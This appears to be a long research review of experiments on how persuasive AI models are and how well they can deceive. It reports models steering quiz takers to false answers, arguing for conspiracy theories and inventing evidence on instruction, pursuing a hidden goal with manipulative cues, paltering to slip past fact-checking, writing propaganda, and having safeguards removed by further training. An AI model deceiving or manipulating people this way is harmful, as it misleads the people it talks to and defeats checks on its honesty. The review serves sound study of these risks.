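A developer's own training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than the model's size does. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be equally large, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. Selecting replies also made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A deceiver may therefore not need the largest models.

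The value of particular training methods is less settled. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse pattern with 835 participants. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments made it more persuasive, but training it afterwards to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added nothing. The study tested written texts instead of conversations and started from a model already trained on conspiracy websites, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

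In the 2025 study, the features that increased persuasion most also tended to increase the number of claims. The instruction to use facts raised the newer GPT-4o's claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. Instructions based on well-known psychological techniques worked less well, and two of them, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing), worked worse than the plain instruction to persuade. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

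The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so talkative or agreeable participants cannot explain this pattern. But an instruction to use facts changes the content of a reply as well as the number of claims in it. Claim density was the best single predictor of persuasion, accounting for 44% of the explainable variation across all conditions and 75% among models that commercial developers had trained.

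In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 argue against it. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. This is good causal evidence that factual argument matters, though the model was arguing for the truth, where real evidence is plentiful.

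### More persuasive, less accurate

A persuader who needs many claims may not have enough true ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations in their study and used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of each. The model's ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims more accurate than not, but claims were usually less accurate where persuasion was greater.

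| Change | Accurate claims before | Accurate claims after |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts | 78% | 62% |
| Telling GPT-4.5 to use facts (second experiment) | 70% | 56% |
| Telling GPT-4.5 to use facts (third experiment) | 82% | 72% |

The share of claims that were accurate was also about 13 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older version. The researchers then looked at the combinations of model, instructions and training that they expected to work best. These had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and made 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. About 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

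The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. The model was 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that chance could explain. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of what wholesale fabrication could do. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that models get more facts wrong when they have to produce many.

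People barely notice when claims in a conversation are inaccurate. After each conversation in the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between their answers and the share of claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in suspicion. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learnt a lot, and about as strongly with changing their minds. Errors in the automated fact-checking would weaken any such correlation, but only very large errors would hide a strong one.

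The psychologist Tom Stafford is more optimistic about fact-based persuasion. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes his argument that if persuasion requires evidence, people can be persuaded only of things someone can reasonably claim. This limit would protect people well if they could recognise bad evidence, but when they can't, claims that merely sound like evidence can persuade them too.

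The main advantage of false claims to a deceiver may be that the supply is unlimited. An invented statistic seems to persuade about as well as a real one, so a deceiver has little reason to lie when the truth would serve. But someone arguing for a falsehood has fewer real facts to use, and can add invented ones without making listeners noticeably more suspicious. Many of the claims could still be true. The car seller might correctly explain how spark plugs wear, what a tune-up involves and what it usually costs, and lie only about this engine.

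These experiments concern opinions on policy, which have no correct answer, so they do not show how easily an AI could persuade someone of a false fact. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

### Confidence, warmth and arguing back

Confident wording may also help explain the AI's success. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer quiz takers towards particular answers. Claude wrote about five times as many words as the people did. When the researchers considered several features of the text together, Claude's greater use of "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", significantly explained its advantage, but word count no longer did.

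This does not seem to hold generally. Schoenegger and colleagues found that another model, DeepSeek v3, used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive. In the experiments with debaters, the AI used fewer maximizers than people did, and adjusting for confident wording did not reduce its lead. A two-option quiz may leave less room for evidence than a policy discussion, so that a confident tone counts for more.

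Warmth is harder to separate from information, because chatbots tend to offer both. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences to the human persuaders' two, agreed with people more often and exchanged more pleasantries. Costello and colleagues separated the two by telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them. It then did much less to build rapport but presented about as much evidence, and belief in the conspiracy fell by 11.6 points, about the same as before. Their experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so warmth might still add a little.

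People may also argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many people considered an AI's position fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

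People's beliefs about their partner caused this effect, since only those beliefs differed between the groups. It is less clear whether they explain the AI's lead over people. Schoenegger and colleagues found that about half of those talking with a human thought they were talking with an AI, and this half was no more or less persuaded than the rest. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found the same. But the magazine Reason reports that in a debate experiment with GPT-4, people who believed they faced an AI moved further towards their opponent's view. Guesses like these are weaker evidence than Tomaino's experiments because the beliefs were not randomly assigned, and losing an argument might make someone suspect an AI.

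People's tendency to argue less with a machine could also explain part of the result when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down. Participants rated the constrained version 7.5 points more human-like, and may have argued with it more because of that. Shorter, slower messages also leave more time to think of objections. Opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny usually fade faster, but the AI's effects lasted at least as well as those of the human persuaders, which counts somewhat against this explanation. If people do argue less with a machine, an AI that pretends to be human would lose that advantage.

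### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues' data fit several explanations for why extra claims help. Each claim might add a little weight, as it would for someone evaluating evidence carefully. Or a longer list might be more likely to include a claim that persuades a particular listener. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of changing someone's mind. The chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. People might also barely evaluate the claims and instead take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

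Costello and colleagues' results suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. When they asked the model to be brief, it used about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. At 0.30 points per claim, the effect should have been about 2.6 points smaller. Instead, the estimated effect was 2.7 points larger, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. The 0.30 figure comes from political opinions and may not apply to conspiracy theories, but the result fits the idea that a few relevant facts can produce most of the effect, as does the debaters' success with fewer than five claims.

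Making more claims may not help with every goal either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their opinions.

If people judge a case by the number of claims in it, a deceiver can add almost any plausible claim to make it more persuasive. If persuasion instead depends on finding the one claim that suits the listener, making many claims compensates for not knowing which one that is, and a deceiver who already knew the listener well might need only one.

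## Persuading people of things that are false

A deceiver has to persuade people of something false. If falsehoods are harder to argue for than truths, the fact that AI is more persuasive than people in policy conversations is weak evidence that it can deceive.

### Whether truth should help

Truth should help a persuader, because people respond more to strong arguments and true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) adds that when AI can produce arguments with almost no effort, their quality matters more, which should favour people arguing for true claims. A falsehood may also conflict with other things the listener knows.

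Evidence may only need to look accurate to be persuasive. Listeners barely notice inaccurate claims in a conversation, so a persuader willing to invent evidence can choose whatever would be most convincing, while an honest one is limited to real evidence.

It is hard to measure whether people are easier to persuade of true claims than false ones, because they already believe many true things. If 70% of people would answer a question correctly on their own, someone who argues for the correct answer will find about 70% agreement without having influenced anybody. A fair test has to compare people's answers after true and false persuasion with what they would have answered alone.

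### A quiz with secret instructions

Schoenegger and colleagues compared human and AI persuaders in a quiz experiment. In February 2025 they recruited 1,242 Americans, of whom 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a ten-question quiz. The quiz takers worked alone (180 people), with a human persuader (354) or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (354). Every question had two possible answers. For each question, the software privately told the persuader the correct answer and randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards or away from it. The pair then exchanged typed messages for two to three minutes. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not be helpful.

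The researchers paid a £5 fee, plus £10 bonuses to the 50 most persuasive human persuaders (about one in seven) and to 75 of the most accurate quiz takers. The human baseline is ordinary online workers with a modest incentive, who are closer to the random lay people in the policy experiments than to the debaters.

One true trivia statement was that Darwin made his scientific voyage on the *Beagle*. A human persuader who had to make a quiz taker reject it wrote that Darwin had sailed on the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude, talking to another quiz taker, wrote that Darwin's ship was the *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* belonged to Captain Cook. Claude's falsehood swapped two real ships, so both names would sound familiar.

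| | With Claude | With a human | Claude's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers followed true steering | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Quiz takers followed false steering | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points (5.9 to 14.8) |

Claude's lead was about three times as large for false answers as for true ones. Some of that difference is a ceiling effect, because the human persuaders left little room for improvement when arguing for the truth. About a third of the questions asked for forecasts, such as whether the stock market would be higher in two weeks, and for these the software could give persuaders only the recent trend. Claude still led on settled facts, where quiz takers followed its false steering 40.0% of the time and the humans' 28.2%.

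### The effect on a score

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The table gives the accuracy figures as scores out of ten for a quiz taker whose partner always steered them in the same direction.

| Partner | Correct answers out of ten | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | – |
| Claude, always truthful | 8.2 | +1.2 |
| Human, always truthful | 7.8 | +0.8 |
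| Human, always deceptive | 6.2 | −0.8 |
| Claude, always deceptive | 5.5 | −1.5 |

(The number of correct answers does not exactly match the number of times people followed the steering. For forecasts, the researchers judged accuracy by what later happened, but judged whether people followed the steering by the recent trend.)

A deceptive Claude lowered a quiz taker's number of correct answers about twice as much as a deceptive human did. Roughly half of the steering in the actual quiz was false, so the expected score was (82.4 + 55.1) / 2 = 68.8% with Claude and (78.0 + 62.4) / 2 = 70.2% with a human, which means that neither partner helped on average.

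Quiz takers followed Claude's true steering far more often than its false steering, mostly because of what they already knew. Alone, they had odds of 70.2 to 29.8, or about 2.4 to 1, of answering correctly. Claude's true steering roughly doubled those odds to 4.7 to 1, and its false steering roughly halved them to 1.2 to 1. Quiz takers still resisted false steering slightly more often than they followed it, largely because many of them knew the answer. The two effects on the odds were about equally strong, so they give no sign that Claude was more persuasive when it steered people toward the truth. This calculation uses group averages and could hide differences between questions.

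Schoenegger and colleagues then ran a follow-up with 559 people and DeepSeek v3. On the two types of question that both experiments used, quiz takers followed DeepSeek toward wrong answers 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the human persuaders in the first experiment. When the persuaders steered toward correct answers, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the follow-up had no human persuaders, so participants weren't randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a person. Across all the follow-up's questions, including new ones about personal finance and conspiracy theories, DeepSeek lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8% when it steered people toward wrong answers.

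### Losing influence over ten questions

Quiz takers followed Claude more often than they followed human persuaders, but the gap shrank by about 1 percentage point per question, from about 13 points on the first to about 4 on the tenth. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and shrank by 0.8 points per question, so it had disappeared by the end. The human persuaders' influence stayed level.

The decline came mainly from false steering, which people followed 1.6 points less often with each question, while their response to Claude's true steering showed no clear decline. Schoenegger and colleagues also found that after quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. With human partners, the same experience made almost no difference (60.0% before, 59.1% after).

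An AI plausibly loses more credibility than a person does when a listener catches it in a falsehood. People who see through one false answer may simply know more and would resist later ones anyway, but that should also have reduced the human persuaders' influence, and it did not. The loss of credibility would matter little to a seller who needs to tell only one lie about an engine, but it would matter more in a deception that requires many separate lies.

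### How much the listener knows

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four newer experiments that help explain when truth gives an advantage. The last compared GPT-5 with human persuaders on questions about physics, probability and logic that most people find difficult. Each participant discussed five questions with the same adviser and learnt the correct answer after each. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time.

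| Adviser's answer on the fifth question | GPT-5 won agreement | Humans won agreement |
|---|---|---|
| True | 78% | 65% |
| False | 63% | 33% |

GPT-5 persuaded people of false answers nearly twice as often as the human advisers did, a gap of 30 percentage points. Each rate comes from only 60 or 70 conversations, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger. The human advisers were clearly more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones. This difference may have been smaller for GPT-5, but the experiment was too small to establish that.

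The human advisers did worst when arguing for a false answer they had earlier rejected, succeeding 26% of the time, compared with 43% when they had originally chosen the false answer themselves. This may mean that untrained people argue badly for things they do not believe, a handicap that a language model may not share. However, the questions that advisers had answered correctly were probably easier, so the other person also had better reasons to resist.

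The earlier experiments used GPT-4.5 and varied how sure the participants were. In the first experiment, participants were very unsure about the final question, and the model won agreement for 82% of false answers and 76% of true ones, which was not a detectable difference. True answers were more persuasive on the opening questions, about which participants were very confident. Across the first two experiments, when the model disagreed with participants on the first question, it persuaded them 84% of the time with a true answer and 57% with a false one.

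In those opening conversations, people who heard a false argument had been confident in the right answer, and people who heard a true one had been confident in a wrong answer. People who are right may be better able to defend their reasons than people who are wrong. The third experiment supports this explanation. When participants received no feedback, the model again argued more persuasively for true answers in conversation, but a bare message naming the "correct" answer was no more persuasive when that answer was true. True claims therefore seem to be more persuasive mainly when listeners know enough to test them.

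Knowing the right answer only partly protects people from being persuaded of a wrong one. The third experiment ended with a question that participants had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The model then argued for the wrong answer and persuaded 42% of them to abandon the right one.

Being wrong repeatedly did not necessarily reduce the model's influence either. In the same experiment, when participants had seen the correct answers, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row won the last argument 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. When they had not seen the answers, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. This seems to conflict with the decline in the quiz, where the researchers revealed the answers only at the end. But the quiz was easier, so people had more chances to catch a falsehood themselves,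 and a decline of 1.6 points per question would be too small to detect in experiments of this size.

Even people who saw the answers could not tell whether a bad adviser was lying. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser as about equally likely to be mistaken (5.7 out of 7) and to be following instructions to mislead them (5.9). A deceiver whose false claim is discovered may therefore be able to present it as an honest mistake.

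### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories can matter much more to people than quiz answers do, and the first evidence on them was encouraging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that talking with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The 2026 study tested whether the same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories.

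In four studies, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. They kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75. An AI then argued either for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. Automated fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false, so the AI was almost always being deceptive when it argued for one.

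The first study used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. Arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points (95% interval 12.2 to 15.1), and arguing against one lowered it by 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1). The study did not show that either effect was larger. In the second study, the ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Despite its safeguards, it argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

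These figures measure change from before the conversation to after it, because the study had no control conversation. This is a small problem, since earlier experiments with the same design found almost no change after an unrelated chat. The study also had no human persuaders, which is a bigger limitation for comparing AI with people. It shows that a deceptive AI can be very persuasive, but not that it matches or exceeds a person at convincing people of conspiracy theories.

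Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Truth may therefore help with large changes of mind even if it does not help on average. Participants nevertheless rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory, and their trust in AI rose more. One likely reason is that they already half believed the theory, so an AI that argued for it seemed to be on their side.

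The fourth study tested newer models with their normal safeguards. Its instructions explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

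Claude raised belief the most, even though its proportion of false claims was half that of the other two models. A model can therefore promote a falsehood very effectively without relying on false claims for most of its case. Because the models differ in many other ways, this result does not show that false claims weaken an argument.

In the same study, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against a theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 points with every model, and these increases could have been due to chance. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. That would hinder a deceiver who needs people to spread a falsehood, but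 not one who only needs to persuade someone to buy something.

### Corrections, accurate claims and refusals

The new beliefs were easy to reverse. After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI with the full transcript rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the conditions were nearly ideal, because the correction came immediately and addressed exactly what each person had heard. Someone deceived by a seller or a fraudster usually gets no such help until after they have acted.

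In the third study, the researchers tried instead to prevent the harm by instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its effect when arguing against them hardly changed (11.0 points).

Two things caused the drop. In 14.8% of the conversations where it should have promoted the theory, the model did not do so, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. If x is the average rise in the remaining 85.2%, then

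0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55

which gives x = 7.8. Roughly 4 points of the 7-point drop therefore came from the model being less persuasive when it did argue for the theory, and 3 from the conversations in which it did not.

A 7.8-point rise in belief is still large for a model that mostly told the truth. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, and placing true statements side by side so that they implied something false. In the first three studies, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Checking claims one by one would therefore miss a lot of deception.

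GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last study, usually would not promote the theories when instructed to. It argued for them in 21.4% of those conversations, argued against them in 62.5%, and refused outright in 15.6%. As a result, belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. This shows that a developer can make a capable model unwilling to deceive in this way, and that the other developers had not done so. It is not evidence that GPT-5.2 lacks the ability. Researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards by training it further, and someone with the same access to GPT-5.2 might be able to do the same.

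### Manipulating often and manipulating well

An AI can also mislead people about its own purpose. In the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour a risky investment fund. The study covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with a model that was given the goal and told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Others talked with a model that was also told to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The rest read one-sided information cards.

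In the policy conversations, software found manipulative cues in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. These rates are approximate, because the software agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. The next table shows what share of the people who initially disagreed with the goal of the AI or the cards ended up agreeing with it. The shares are calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

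| | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| AI with a hidden goal | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| AI with a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate | 49% | 65% | 55% |

On policy, the model used manipulative cues more than three times as often when instructed to, but changed hardly any more minds. The small difference in policy and finance could be chance. The instructions clearly made the model more persuasive only in health. Telling a model not to deceive may do little to limit its influence when it still has a hidden goal.

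People changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These tactics were not randomly assigned, however, so the model may have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

The differences between topics are also hard to interpret, because the cards varied in strength. The health cards, which presented invented reviews from a focus group, were the most persuasive of the three sets and so made the AI look weaker by comparison. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safeguards made it cautious.

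The finance result also held for small amounts of real money. When participants could stake a bonus on the investment plan they had just chosen, 62% did so after talking with the manipulative AI, compared with 52% after reading the cards. On policy and health, the AI had no clear effect on whether people gave up money.

The study is only indirect evidence about persuading people of falsehoods. The funds and supplements were fictional and the policies were matters of opinion, so no answer was false. It also compared AI with cards instead of human persuaders. It is useful here mainly because it covers a range of countries. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, for example, Indian participants were less likely to become more certain of their views but more likely to act on them. The quiz and the GPT-5 experiment compared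 AI with people at arguing for false answers, but both recruited only in the United States.

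## Writing plausible falsehoods and whether readers detect them

A persuader in conversation can answer doubts as they come up, but a false tweet or news article has to be believable as it stands. Language models easily write false statements that look true, often without anyone asking them to.

### Why false text comes easily

In its initial training, a language model learns to give high probability to text that resembles what people have written. How likely a sentence is depends largely on its form, so a date is likely after "She was born on", whoever she is. If the training text often mentioned her birthday, the right date is more likely than the others, but if it never did, hundreds of dates are about equally likely, and the model may state one of them as confidently as it would state the right one. Inventing a date is no harder for the model than giving a real one because it generates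 both in the same way, and the same is true of names, statistics and citations.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that models would make such errors even if every sentence in their training text were true. They compare writing with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and false ones. Suppose half the statements to sort are valid and half are random falsehoods, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then

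error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of possible valid statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after initial training. The factor of 2 arises because each falsehood above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the sorting errors but more than 1/|E| to the writing errors. A similar argument covers valid statements below the threshold. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If δ is small, a model that missorts 10% of birthday claims will therefore get nearly 20% wrong when it writes them.

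A related result is that models are most at risk of getting rarely mentioned facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Few readers know the facts that few people have written about, so a model tends to invent things where readers are least able to notice.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged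 ones, so training on their ratings can also reward confident invention.

### Falsehoods on request

When someone requests a falsehood, this fluency serves a purpose, unlike in an honest error. Jones and Bergen add that a model does not face the social and emotional consequences that discourage people from lying, so it can keep arguing for a weak position when a person might give up.

Lying on purpose, unlike hallucinating, requires knowing the truth well enough to avoid telling it by accident. Models seem to have some of this knowledge. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are fairly good at estimating whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right.

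Models have complied with most requests to write falsehoods. *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 complied with 80 of 102 requests for false tweets and 99 of 101 requests for accurate ones. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 2,200 requests for material such as false voting dates and invented scandals about British politicians. Most models broadly complied without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. The few that refused also refused harmless requests about elections, so their safeguards were responding to the subject as well as to the deception.

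### Early experiments with tweets and propaganda

Spitale and colleagues compared tweets written by GPT-3 with tweets by ordinary Twitter users on 11 subjects, including vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Half of the 220 tweets were true, and half were written by GPT-3. The 697 participants judged whether each tweet they saw was accurate and whether a person had written it.

Participants recognised 92% of the human-written false tweets as false and 89% of GPT-3's, so GPT-3 deceived them slightly more often. It had a larger advantage with accurate tweets. Participants recognised 84% of GPT-3's accurate tweets as accurate, compared with 72% of those written by people. GPT-3's clearer writing seems to have helped true messages more than false ones. Participants recognised most false tweets from both sources, probably because the tweets repeated well-known myths that many readers had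 already rejected.

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) used less familiar claims and a more professional human baseline. They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that journalists and researchers had linked to Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from the original article, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and had it write three versions. In December 2021, they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim.

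| What participants had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from prompts edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles per topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

Unedited GPT-3 articles had 83% of the original propaganda's effect (19.1 points compared with 23.0), and a little human help closed the gap. The last row probably overstates the benefit of selecting the best articles, because the researchers identified them from participants' own responses, and some will have ranked highest by luck. The original propaganda was also a modest standard for comparison, since it contained typing and grammatical errors and only 39% of readers found it trustworthy.

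### Newer models and a real campaign

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) repeated much of Goldstein and colleagues' test with articles from a working propaganda site. The site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other outlets almost word for word, and then it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets persuaded readers, and there was no significant difference between them in persuasiveness or in how credible they made the site seem. After the change, the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, though other changes at the site may have contributed.

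The human text in this comparison came from established outlets such as the Russian state broadcaster RT, so the AI matched writing that already had an audience. But the AI was mainly used to rewrite news, which it can do cheaply, and it had little need to invent. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news mostly served to make the site's wholly fictional stories look genuine. One of these stories claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

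The largest newer experiment, Stefkovics and Gere's *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (2026), also found that people rated AI-written and human-written fake news as almost equally real. It surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in mid-2025. Each rated eight news items about the war in Ukraine on a four-point scale of how real they seemed. In countries that do not border Russia or Ukraine, fake items averaged 2.19 when GPT-4o wrote them and 2.14 when people did. The gap was the same size in countries that border either one, and people were about equally willing to share both kinds of fake news.

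GPT-4o had an advantage in this experiment because people had already supplied the false claims. The researchers gave it each human-written headline and asked it to add detail and a picture. The experiment therefore tests how well a model embellishes a falsehood more than how well it invents one. It also covers a single subject, and results may differ on others. Stefkovics and Gere cite an American experiment on COVID-19 in which readers judged AI-written fake news less accurate than human-written fake news but were about as willing to share it.

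The newer studies therefore don't contradict the early results or show that AI has become better than people at this task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that AI can match human experts at persuasive writing in general when the text is static. AI's lead over people is much clearer in conversation, where it can make dozens of claims instead of the one or two that fit in a headline. The newest model in these experiments was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the best models of late 2026 may well write more convincing falsehoods than the ones that tied with people.

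### How well people detect lies

Matching people at writing plausible falsehoods is a useful ability because people are poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without training or special aids, whether strangers were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

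Because people do better with truths, their accuracy depends on how often they meet lies. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, gives a simple formula in *Deception and Deception Detection*:

accuracy = share of truths × accuracy on truths + share of lies × accuracy on lies

Most experiments use equal numbers of true and false messages, so accuracy rates of 61% for truths and 47% for lies give an overall accuracy of 0.5 × 61 + 0.5 × 47 = 54%. If only one message in ten were a lie, overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 47 = 59.6%, although people would be no better at spotting lies.

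Levine's truth-default theory explains the imbalance. People presume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, and this usually serves them well because most communication is honest. *Response* (Stel and van Dijk, 2021) describes a rival account, in which people look for reliable signs of lying and, when they find none, guess that the message is honest because most are. On either account, a false message with nothing obviously wrong in it will usually be believed.

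Language models rarely write incompetently, which may also remove one of the signs of deception that people look for. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) combined studies of what makes someone seem deceptive, and found a strong correlation with seeming incompetent (0.59).

Bond and DePaulo found that people judged whether someone was lying about as accurately from written transcripts as from recordings with sound. Having no face or voice should therefore give an AI little advantage over a person who lies in writing. The words themselves may also reveal little. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) studied arguments by people who did not believe what they were arguing, and separated this from whether the arguments were factually wrong. Such deception left no consistent marks in the language, and software that had detected lies well in other datasets did little better than chance.

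People can detect lies more accurately by actively looking for evidence. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), structured methods such as strategic questioning or judging how detailed an account is can raise accuracy to about 70%. Unplanned questions may do harm. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers who merely hear someone being questioned become more likely to believe that person but no more accurate in their judgements.

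### Telling AI text from human text

Participants in Spitale and colleagues' study could not distinguish GPT-3's tweets from human ones, so they could not have treated the AI tweets with extra care. They thought a person had written 63% of the human tweets and 63% of GPT-3's.

Most later studies agree, though some find that readers have a little skill at detection. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, which had 2,340 participants, nearly all the models released since 2022 passed as human more than half the time, and two did so more often than the human writers. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. That is better than guessing, but the lecturers still mistook more than a third of the human passages for AI writing.

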